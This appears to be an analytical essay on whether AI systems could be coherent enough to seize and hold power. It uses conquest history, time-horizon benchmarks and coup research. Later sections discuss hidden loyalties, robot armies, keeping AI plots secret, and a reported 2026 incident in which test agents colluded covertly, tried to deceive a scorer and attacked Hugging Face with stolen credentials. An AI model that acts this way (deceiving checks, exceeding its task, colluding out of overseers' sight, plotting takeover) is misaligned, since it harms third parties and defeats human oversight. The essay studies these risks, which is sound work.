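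The two sides are largely talking about different quantities. One is the share of an agent's remaining failures that comes from variance. The other is how often the agent fails, which also affects whether it could seize power. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts can carry out much of a plan, even if that failure is completely random. Sohl-Dickstein himself says that AI companies are working very hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

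They also disagreed about deceptive schemers, systems that behave well under observation while pursuing some other end. The critic said the paper assumes they don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer's failures count as bias because it consistently brings about an outcome its developers do not want. But the test detects this bias only if the schemer acts on its aim during the test. A schemer that answers science questions honestly adds nothing to measured bias, and the critic is right that it could look incoherent but friendly.

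A commenter defending the paper argued more indirectly that a capable model with a fixed wrong objective should fail in the same way each time, because it has a constant goal and the ability to pursue it. Mostly random failures are therefore some evidence that a model has no such objective. This argument works when the objective would affect the answer, but it probably wouldn't affect the answer to a chemistry exam question. Another critical post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, adds that the single figure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

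Of the four kinds of coherence, the paper mainly provides evidence about run-to-run consistency, and only about consistency in errors. Two runs that solved the same problem by quite different routes would not count as inconsistent.

### Time horizons

The best-known evidence on persistence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the time people took. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

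The horizon at 80 per cent success is much shorter than at 50 per cent. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could complete almost all of it. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model passes nearly every task, too few hard ones remain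 to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

A model's 80 per cent horizon can be much shorter than its 50 per cent horizon because success falls off gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5's odds of success were even on tasks of 137 minutes and four to one on tasks of 25 minutes, so each halving of task length multiplied the odds by roughly 1.76. If the same curve continued, GPT-5 would reach 95 per cent success only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks of about half a minute.

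Those last two figures are only illustrations, because the real relationship is less regular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in the success rate could also greatly change a horizon within that range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes.

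A model with a 50 per cent success rate on two-hour tasks might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest, or it might have an even chance on every one. The time horizon is the same in both cases, but the first model is perfectly consistent from run to run and the second is very inconsistent. The first could learn which tasks to avoid, and the second could often succeed by trying again.

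The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

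### Benchmarks and working days

In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

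Companies' records of their own work show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimates for October 2026. Agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour ones without human intervention, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users.

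These figures suggest a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours at most in OpenAI's research, well short of the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a rival's model in the spring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the gap to the benchmarks. He argues that tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong are tidier than most real work, so they overstate the models' abilities. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

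The comparison is rough. The internal figures could be too low, because a researcher may step in when the agent would have managed alone, or too high, because work that looks finished may contain serious mistakes. But a seizure of power would resemble the untidy work more than the benchmark, since an AI system would have no automatic test for things like whether a general was about to change sides.

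Models' horizons can lengthen while their errors become more scattered. A newer model may complete many more long tasks than an older one, and so have a smaller total error, while chance accounts for a larger share of its remaining failures. Horizons are also an imperfect measure of persistence, because a model can hold to its aim throughout a long task and still fail because it lacks some knowledge.

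### Stated preferences and goal drift

Hägele and colleagues give an example of unstable preferences. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same two-choice question about being disconnected, its answer switched on almost every run. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it does not show how the model typically behaves.

Mazeika and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. Larger models' choices fitted the function better and contained fewer circular preferences. This is the most direct evidence that models have something like consistent preferences, but the method favours that result. A model that must pick one of two outcomes cannot show that it has no ranking of them, and a statistical fit to many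 answers smooths over reversals like Sonnet 4's. A model may also act differently as an agent than it answers on a questionnaire.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal given in their instructions when they are exposed to competing goals as they work. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already present in the text. These models are now old, and newer ones may well keep to their goals for longer, but the test was much shorter than the two years Cortés spent conquering Mexico.

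### Aims that nobody assigned

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers supplied the aim. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with definite targets because bias is defined relative to a target, and they left hidden goals for later work. METR's tasks also come with instructions. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI system would form an aim of its own, and so little about the attempt, the first stage of a seizure.

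Test results are more informative about execution. The skills that let an agent finish a day of programming for an employer would mostly be just as useful if it were working for itself. An agent with its own aim might even do better than its test results if it had been putting less effort into the tasks it was given.

An agent might also do worse outside a test, because tests make persistence easier. The agent's instructions state the goal for the whole run. An aim that arose halfway through a run would have no such support, and would disappear when the run ended unless the agent wrote it down or training had built it into the model. Cortés, by contrast, could remember that he wanted Mexico without writing it down. Most tests of persistence also last hours or days of human working time and have no opponent trying to make the agent fail, so they offer almost no evidence about holding power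 for years.

How reliable an agent must be to seize power depends on what happens if it fails. An AI system that could repeatedly try to copy itself to an outside computer, without anyone noticing the failures, could manage with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Pizarro had one chance at Cajamarca, and the 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to whether an AI system could carry out a step like that.

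## Soldiers, officials and allies

An unreliable agent can get through a dangerous step if other people catch its mistakes or carry on without it. The conquistadors had many other people to rely on at the siege of Tenochtitlan, where about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside an estimated 50,000 to 200,000 native allies. Restall puts the Spanish share of the attackers below 1 per cent in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press), while Kokotajlo puts it at 2 per cent. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall also estimates that the attackers outnumbered the defenders by four or five to one. On that estimate, the larger side won, but it is still unclear how so few Spaniards came to profit from the victory.

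An AI system might be able to seize power with far fewer human cooperators than a human conqueror needs. Whether it could also succeed while being less coherent than a human conqueror depends on what cooperators did in human conquests.

### Allies with aims of their own

Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs. Some came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of Tenochtitlan, but more were subjects of the empire, and many came from the three cities that had ruled it. Cortés had no firm command over them. At the end of June 1521, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, killed more than a dozen others, and executed the prisoners on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allies went home, then came back in July, when the defenders had retreated into one district of the island. Restall writes that after the surrender, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were the powers best placed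 to dominate the region.

Allies played a similar part farther south. Between 1524 and 1528, many thousands of warriors from central Mexico and Oaxaca invaded Guatemala with a few hundred Spaniards, and hundreds of the warriors settled there. *Excerpt: Memories of Conquest* (Matthew, 2012) explains that their descendants remembered a joint campaign. Those memories also justified the descendants' privileges over their Maya neighbours, so they are not disinterested evidence. But many Europeans of the time also recognised that Spain could not have expanded in the region without native allies.

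*Review of Indian Conquistadors* (Gallup-Diaz, 2010) summarises a volume of essays on these allies, edited by Matthew and Michel Oudijk. In one essay, Oudijk and Restall argue that the alliances, and the way one conquest led to the next, followed patterns older than the Spaniards' arrival. In another, Florine Asselbergs examines histories that the allies painted on cloth. The painters depicted the campaigns with the Spaniards as they had earlier conquests, with their own people as the victors.

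The Tlaxcalans would have wanted Tenochtitlan humbled whatever Cortés did, so he did not have to supply all the motivation for the war. Some confusion in a leader does less harm when his allies already want much the same outcome. But the Tlaxcalans had not taken the city before he came, so his presence evidently mattered.

### What the cooperators supplied

The Spaniards depended on other people for at least four things:

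- Force: allies did most of the fighting, and went on doing it. Kokotajlo notes that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring states straight after his victory, and that Albuquerque used local troops to police and garrison his ports.
- Food and transport: allies came as carriers and cooks as well as warriors. When the Aztecs stopped supplying the Spaniards' quarters in June 1520, the expedition had to fight its way out of the city within days.
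- Local knowledge: native lords and guides led the Spaniards along existing roads. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom the Spaniards had received on the Gulf coast, translated Nahuatl into Maya, and Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya, put the Maya into Spanish. Cortés's first talks with Moctezuma went through both of them.
- Correction: in Díaz's account, a lord of Tetzcoco who had stayed after the June defeat advised Cortés to stop his assaults for some days and let hunger and thirst weaken the defenders.

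Cooperators also made mistakes. While Cortés was away dealing with Narváez, his captain Pedro de Alvarado ignored instructions to keep the peace and massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival. The revolt that followed nearly destroyed the expedition.

Officials mattered as much as soldiers. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards at first ruled through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They did not have to design a government, which would have been difficult without speaking the language. But local rulers could lose their authority. Moctezuma's subjects turned against him as he carried out Cortés's orders, until he could no longer calm them.

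### Why rulers stay dependent

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out a general theory of this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival*. In their theory, the selectorate is the people who have some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. A ruler stays in power by giving coalition members more than a rival could credibly promise them.

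A simplified version shows what that costs. Let *R* be the ruler's yearly income, *W* the number of people in the coalition, *S* the size of the selectorate, and *d* the value that members put on a payment next year compared with the same payment now. A rival can offer the members all of *R* in his first year. But he will then choose a permanent coalition of his own, and a member who changes sides has only a *W*/*S* chance of a place in it. To keep the coalition loyal, the ruler must spend this much a year:

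(1 − *d*)*R* / (1 − *dW*/*S*).

Suppose the ruler has 1,000 pesos a year and needs the support of 100 people from a selectorate of 10,000, and *d* is 0.9. He must spend about 101 pesos, or roughly one peso for each supporter. If the selectorate has only 200 people, his supporters have a much better chance of a place under the rival, and the cost rises to about 182 pesos.

If machines replace 99 of the 100 members, but the last one could still bring the ruler down alone, then with a selectorate of 10,000 the ruler must still spend about 100 pesos, all of it on that one person. In this simple model, the ruler's spending falls to zero only when he needs nobody. Partial automation barely reduces it, because the bargaining power moves to the few people he still needs.

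A ruler's payments to supporters also have to be dependable. Supporters who see the ruler cheat one of them will expect the same treatment, and a rival's offer will look better. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya began as allies of the Spaniards, but turned against them when Alvarado demanded gold, and fought a guerrilla war until 1530.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites this theory and argues that AI could end the dependence it describes. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what that would mean for coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and says they would be far more capable than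 those of 2025.

At present, anyone staging a coup has to persuade soldiers to take part. Soldiers in established democracies usually refuse, partly because they expect other soldiers to refuse. Even after a successful coup, officials can resign and workers can strike. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that met such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government. If robots could do the work of soldiers and AI systems the work of officials, and all of them obeyed one person, refusal would no longer stop that person, who could later replace his own supporters as well.

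Davidson and his colleagues describe four ways to gain control of a robot army. A military might build its robots to obey one leader even when his orders were illegal. A developer might give them a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command. An attacker might hack them, or a small group might quickly build its own army in secret. The first three require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons. The plotters would not need every unit, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army stayed out. Davidson suggests in the interview that 10 per cent of the AI systems might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

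Automating the work of soldiers and officials removes a check on power only if the AI systems would obey orders that people would refuse. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that governments buy military systems from several suppliers. If that worked, an AI system that replaced a reluctant colonel might be just as likely to refuse.

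### When the AI system is the plotter

The report on coups is about people who use AI to seize power. It mentions only briefly that a coup leader might rely on AI systems that pretended to share his aims and might later seize power themselves. Much of the argument still applies when an AI system is the plotter. Soldiers who no longer hold the weapons cannot refuse to use them, whoever gives the orders. An AI plotter could also succeed with a minority of the deployed systems if the others did nothing.

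An AI system would lack the plotters' official positions, though. A president can demand that military robots obey him, and a chief executive can direct what his company builds. An AI system would have to obtain that control by deceit or hacking, unless people gave it authority. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), this could begin if a company automated AI research, or even replaced its safety researchers, with a system that it didn't know was pursuing its own goals. The system could then gain access to more and more resources while appearing to do its job. Forethought argues that one generation of AI systems could pass a hidden loyalty to the next, and a system with its own aims might try to pass on loyalty to itself in the same way.

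A human coup leader also remembers from month to month what he wants, which the AI systems working for him may not, and he can correct a system that has misunderstood the plan or drifted from it. A coup that relies on erratic AI systems might succeed because one person kept correcting them. Without that person, an AI system would have to remember the plan and notice its own departures from it. A successful coup by people using AI would therefore be weak evidence that an AI system could do the same alone.

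### Fewer promises and less help

An AI system without human allies would owe no one rewards, so it would not need to do some of the work that coherence makes possible. Cortés, by contrast, had promised Narváez's men riches in Tenochtitlan, and when they arrived to find the city turning against them, they thought him a liar. His native allies also expected rewards, and some were still pressing their claims many years after the conquest. Native veterans of the Guatemala campaign petitioned the crown to free them from paying tribute.

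An AI system with fewer human partners would have fewer accounts to keep consistent. Twenty partners make 190 pairs who could compare what they had been told, while five make only ten. If separate instances of the system dealt with separate partners, each instance would have to know what the others had promised. Having fewer partners would reduce how much the instances had to coordinate and leave fewer people who could expose the plan before it began.

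Conquerors' soldiers, officials and allies also made up for their leaders' failures. After the rout of June 1520, the surviving Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala, and they had no plan that could have saved them without it. Allies remembered what the Spaniards had promised and pressed them to honour it. An AI system without such people would need to be more persistent over long periods, because nobody else would continue its work or remind it what it was doing.

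The agent in the earlier example had a 5 per cent risk of a fatal mistake at each of twenty stages. If allies caught half of those mistakes, its chance of getting through every stage would rise from about 36 to about 60 per cent. An agent working alone would have to halve its own rate of fatal mistakes to do as well. The benefit disappears if the allies cause as many fatal mistakes as they prevent, and someone like Alvarado could easily make the allies do more harm than good.

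Other AI systems could check the plotter's work in place of people, but how well they did so would depend on the kind of mistake. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the random scatter shrank but the systematic error remained. Copies of a model could likewise catch one another's random errors and still miss a misjudgement they all shared. Malintzin and the lords of Tetzcoco, by contrast, were useful to Cortés largely because they knew things that no Spaniard knew.

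An AI system that works without people has less need to deal consistently with many partners, but more need to keep to a plan for a long time. That is a disadvantage for a system that resembles present agents, since tests of their persistence mostly cover hours or days. It would benefit a system that could keep to a plan for years but was bad at managing people.

### Chips, power and human hands

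AI systems still depend on people to make and replace their chips and to run the power stations and cooling equipment. People can also switch the machines off. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous in everyday settings as an extremely drunk person, though improving quickly. They expected that people would have to help manufacture and test the first really capable robots, while AI systems designed the robots and managed the workers.

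Their figures give a rough idea of how long the dependence might last. They suppose that factories have made about 100,000 humanoid robots so far, and that a robot costing $100,000 could work five times as many hours as a person. Such a robot might pay for itself in six months, so the number of robots could double about twice a year. Industry employs about a quarter of the world's workers, or roughly 900 million people. Replacing them would take about 180 million robots, which is almost eleven doublings from 100,000 and would take between five and six years.

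MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider automated factories that devote three-quarters of their output to building more factories. These would double in number only every two and a half years, so the same growth would take about 27 years. They think that growth could eventually become much faster than either figure implies. A seizure of power would require robots only in the mines, chip plants, power stations and repair shops that kept the AI system running, and in whatever supplied those places.

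Until then, an AI system plotting to take power would need human labour, but the workers would not have to know about the plot. Tlaxcala's leaders knew that they were making war on Tenochtitlan, whereas a technician who replaces a faulty chip only has to believe that he is working for his usual employer. While the plot stayed secret, the AI system could use the labour of thousands of people without winning their loyalty, provided that its behaviour did not alarm them.

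If an AI system seized power openly, its technicians would then know whom they were serving, and a strike by a few hundred of them might matter more than a protest by a million other people. Like the single remaining coalition member, the last workers the system could not replace would have great bargaining power. The system might pay or threaten them, and it would then have to keep its word for as long as it needed them.

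Other people might knowingly help an AI system for their own reasons. A government or company might believe it was using the system against a rival, much as the lords of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala could believe they were using the Spaniards. Such an ally would bring soldiers, officials and a stable goal, and the system could rely on its continued support as Cortés relied on Tlaxcala's. The system would also have to keep the ally's trust.

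An AI plotting to take power can act early, while it still needs people, but then it has to manage them and deal with them consistently. If it instead waits until robots can do people's work, it has to keep its aim hidden and unchanged for years, probably while its developers retrain or replace it.

### Keeping power with a staff of AI systems

Conquerors often found their own side hardest to manage after they had won. The followers of Pizarro and Almagro fought a civil war over Peru. Even where comrades stayed loyal, a leader's death caused trouble. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk estimated that the Mongol empire had about 110 million people, far more than any other premodern empire, and observed that it promptly split in a war of succession.

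A regime staffed by AI systems might avoid both dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a ruler could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing his AI workforce with fresh copies of it. The guards would then have no ambitions of their own and no families to protect. An AI ruler would not grow old, so it would need no heir.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a more detailed case in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assumed AI systems that could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and asked whether an institution run by such systems could pursue the same values indefinitely. It could store its values in many places and use error-correcting codes to prevent copying errors. Some of its AI staff would still change as they learned, and the three researchers proposed several remedies:

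- For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know.
- It frequently resets systems whose work does not require a long memory.
- Other AI systems supervise and retest those whose work does.
- Many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question, and a majority vote cancels random changes.

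They thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. They argued that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years. They took no firm view on whether anyone would do this.

If they are right, doing without people reduces the need for any single agent to be coherent, and does so most at the stage of keeping power. No instance has to persist for a century if the institution can restart it every week. The starting point still has to be coherent, because each restart restores any confusion in the original. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer from one run to the next when asked about being disconnected, and a fresh copy would have been just as undecided. A majority vote among copies would give an answer, but perhaps only because slightly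 more of them happened to lean that way.

Someone also has to make the staff loyal in the first place. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that people do not yet know how to reliably give an AI system chosen aims. An AI plotter would face the same problem when it built more capable successors. It could avoid this by using only unchanged copies of itself, but those copies would still have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their aims. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions, and if an AI system's values were similar, they would be hard to separate from the rest of what it knew.

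According to Forethought's report on lock-in, an extremely cautious institution with no serious rival could prevent this by halting philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress. An AI system that had seized only one country could not safely stop learning while its neighbours continued.

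## Many copies of one model

A workforce of identical AI systems could help a plotter long before the plotter gained any power. Human conspirators have to find others who want the same thing and trust them not to talk, whereas an AI system might already have thousands of instances at work, all with the same training.

### A large plot with few minds

Some writers on AI takeover think the similarity between copies of a model sets AI systems apart from any human conspiracy. Human brains grow separately, from compressed genetic instructions and in different surroundings, so even brothers can disagree about joining a rebellion. A company, by contrast, can copy a model exactly, and because training is so expensive, companies prefer to train a few models and use them everywhere. One company's instances are therefore likely to descend from a handful of models with broadly similar training, and a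 great many of them could share an aim the company never intended.

On this argument, the size of a plot matters less than the number of independent minds in it. A human plot of several thousand people will probably include someone who exposes it. An equally large plot inside an AI company might depend on the decisions of three or four models. If those models had different goals, they could still bargain, as small groups of people often do successfully.

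The same reasoning applies to models from several companies. Each company's models might form one faction, and a few factions could agree to share power. The factions would not all have to agree, since Cortés and Pizarro both won while fighting other Spaniards. One faction might prefer a deal with people and denounce the rest, but if every faction accused the others, people might not know which to believe.

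A company may make some copies less alike by adapting them to particular jobs and letting them build up their own memories. It would still save money by building them all on one base model and sharing general lessons among them, so any unintended aims in the base model might survive this specialisation.

### How often a secret gets out

Suppose that a plot has *n* members, and that each independently has a chance *r* of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

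1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If a plot has 1,000 members and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 99.3 per cent. If the members are copies of five models, and all the copies of a model decide alike, there are only five independent decisions and the chance falls to 2.5 per cent. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows how much the chance of a leak could depend on whether copies decide alike.

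The low figure holds only if all copies of a model make the same decision. If each copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting, and the outcome varies from run to run, then 1,000 copies are as likely to reveal the plot as 1,000 strangers. The chance of exposure therefore depends largely on whether reports come from a few unusual models or from occasional lapses in every model. The table shows the effect for a plot by 1,000 copies of a single model.

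| Where the 0.5% comes from | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| One model in 200 would report the plot, and all its copies would do so | 0.5% |
| In one model in ten, each copy has a 5% chance of reporting; copies of other models never report | 10% |
| In every model, each copy has a 0.5% chance of reporting | 99.3% |

A single copy has the same average chance of reporting in each row, so someone who tested one copy of each of many models would see the same rate in all three cases.

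Copies of a model must behave far more consistently from run to run to keep a secret than to do most work. An institution that puts a question to 1,000 copies and follows the majority can ignore five odd answers, but five copies that report a plot could expose it. If 1,000 copies vary independently, each must have about a 99.99 per cent chance of keeping quiet for the risk of a leak to stay below 10 per cent. If they faced the choice every day for a month, each copy's daily chance of reporting would have to be about thirty times lower. A plotter could reduce the risk by telling fewer copies, since one that only moves files need not know why.

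Having many copies also makes an attempt more likely. If each of 10,000 instances had an independent one in 10,000 chance of starting a plot, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. Variation between instances therefore makes a plot more likely to start but less likely to succeed, much as disunity among the Spanish let Cortés set out and then nearly ended his expedition.

### Whether copies are one agent

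*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, argues at length that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In the online discussion of it, one reader remarked that nothing would stop the American armed forces from overthrowing their government if they really wanted to, yet they do not. Another replied that a coup is "an act of coordination". Any faction would have to assemble its troops before the authorities stopped it, and then hold power without democratic legitimacy.

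Another commenter used this reply to argue against the fear of AI takeover. The commenter wrote that people who talk about "the AI" launching a coup treat what could be a billion copies of a future model as a single agent. The copies would have to organise themselves, avoid detection and keep control afterwards, all of which humans routinely find difficult.

One participant answered that copies of a model would find it much easier to work together than people do. A developer can make the same adjustment to millions of copies at once, but no general can do that to his soldiers' values, so it makes more sense to call the copies one agent than to call a nation one. Another participant was more worried about a single system that improved itself until it could take over alone, perhaps with copies it had designed to cooperate. In saying so, however, this participant conceded that ordinary copies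 might not work together unaided.

Copies can also share a desire and still be rivals, like Pizarro and Almagro, who both wanted Cuzco. If a model learned to want a high score on its own task, each instance would want a high score for itself, and one might gain by sabotaging another. If the model instead learned to want a particular event in the world, all its instances would want the same thing, but they would still know different things and might disagree about how to bring it about.

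An incident in July 2026 provides the most detailed evidence of how much instances of current models cooperate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them from communicating with one another, but about 1,200 found a way to do so. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

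Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstructed what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95 per cent of the attackers to an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Nearly all the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model. The investigators had access to the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. This reasoning is the main evidence of what the agents believed and wanted, though it may not include everything that influenced them.

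The trouble began with the test, whose designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store that they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help in the store, turning it into a message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

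Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task. But from the published description of the test, they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of each run and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method, so they set out to deceive the scorer. Some tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they had to attack, some worked on falsifying the records of their own runs, and others tried to find out how the scorer worked.

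The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier runs. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack.

They reached some private databases and code, but found nothing that let them deceive the scorer. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's leading coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the agents' control ended these runs. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

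### Successors and sacrifices

The agent that started the board had limited computing time. About ten hours later, a newcomer arrived with the same task and much more time left. The first agent condensed its notes into a file and passed them on, and the newcomer took over. While the newcomer was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it.

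A written handover can thus replace memory, at least for a few days. The founder's purpose survived because the founder left notes that another instance could understand and chose to follow. The similarity between instances may have helped. Messages on the board were often so terse that an outsider would struggle to follow them, but agents understood them immediately, perhaps because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

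Some agents also gave up their own runs. An agent could not normally learn how the scorer worked, because its run ended when it submitted its answer. Several therefore left behind automatic alerts that would message the others once scoring began. A faulty alert could interrupt the scoring and fail the task, and even a perfect one did not benefit the agent that set it. A dozen or more agents helped one volunteer prepare its alert, which revealed part of the scorer's start command that no agent could have obtained alone.

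Other volunteers disabled the programs they were supposed to exploit, to see whether easier versions would replace those programs. One received permission on condition that it accepted "permadeath".

The agents making these sacrifices often had little to lose. An agent that had already seen the answer by an improper route assumed that the scorer would reject its work whatever it did. One such agent hesitated because it had plenty of time left, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Recruiters looked for agents in that position or with little time left, and pressured those who wavered. The agent that had first proposed the alerts prepared one of its own but deleted it minutes before submitting, having decided that the risk to its task was too great.

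### Refusals and confusion

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied. Such scruples rarely had much effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

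None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents (roughly 0.2 to 0.5 per cent) that had considered it, none of which tried. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all of them would stay silent was about 0.2 per cent. Either the true rate was much lower in these conditions, or the agents' decisions were strongly correlated.

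But the agents that didn't report to a person weren't necessarily keeping a secret. Some that considered reporting saw no easy way to reach a person or thought it wasn't their task, and others raised their concern on the board itself. The agents also left many messages where OpenAI could find them. Earlier in July, agents' traffic alone had caused an outage and prompted a security investigation, so people can discover a large plot even if no agent reports it.

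The agents also did not behave like a single mind. They developed rules that let an agent own a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Sometimes this worked well. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file, and the owner thanked it on returning. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal, then went ahead. Another was alarmed to find that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait.

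The agents also could not be sure who had sent a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unintended action, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Copies of one person's mind would presumably need passwords too if they could communicate only by letter.

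Agents used the board to correct some mistakes, but it also spread others. When one agent predicted the time of the next technical reset from very little evidence, others soon showed that it was wrong. But the agents' central assumption, that a scorer would read the records, was also wrong, and it persisted. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so an agent could have passed by submitting the text it had calculated. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist. Like averaging several answers from one model, cooperation removed some individual errors but not the shared one.

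### Common motives without a common plan

The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around its peak. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping their peers. For about 60 per cent, the main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

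The press has described the motive somewhat differently. The Romanian outlet Financiarul, in *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relays an October Fortune report that the agents attacked to keep their methods from being discovered. That motive fits their efforts to mislead the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to deceive people.

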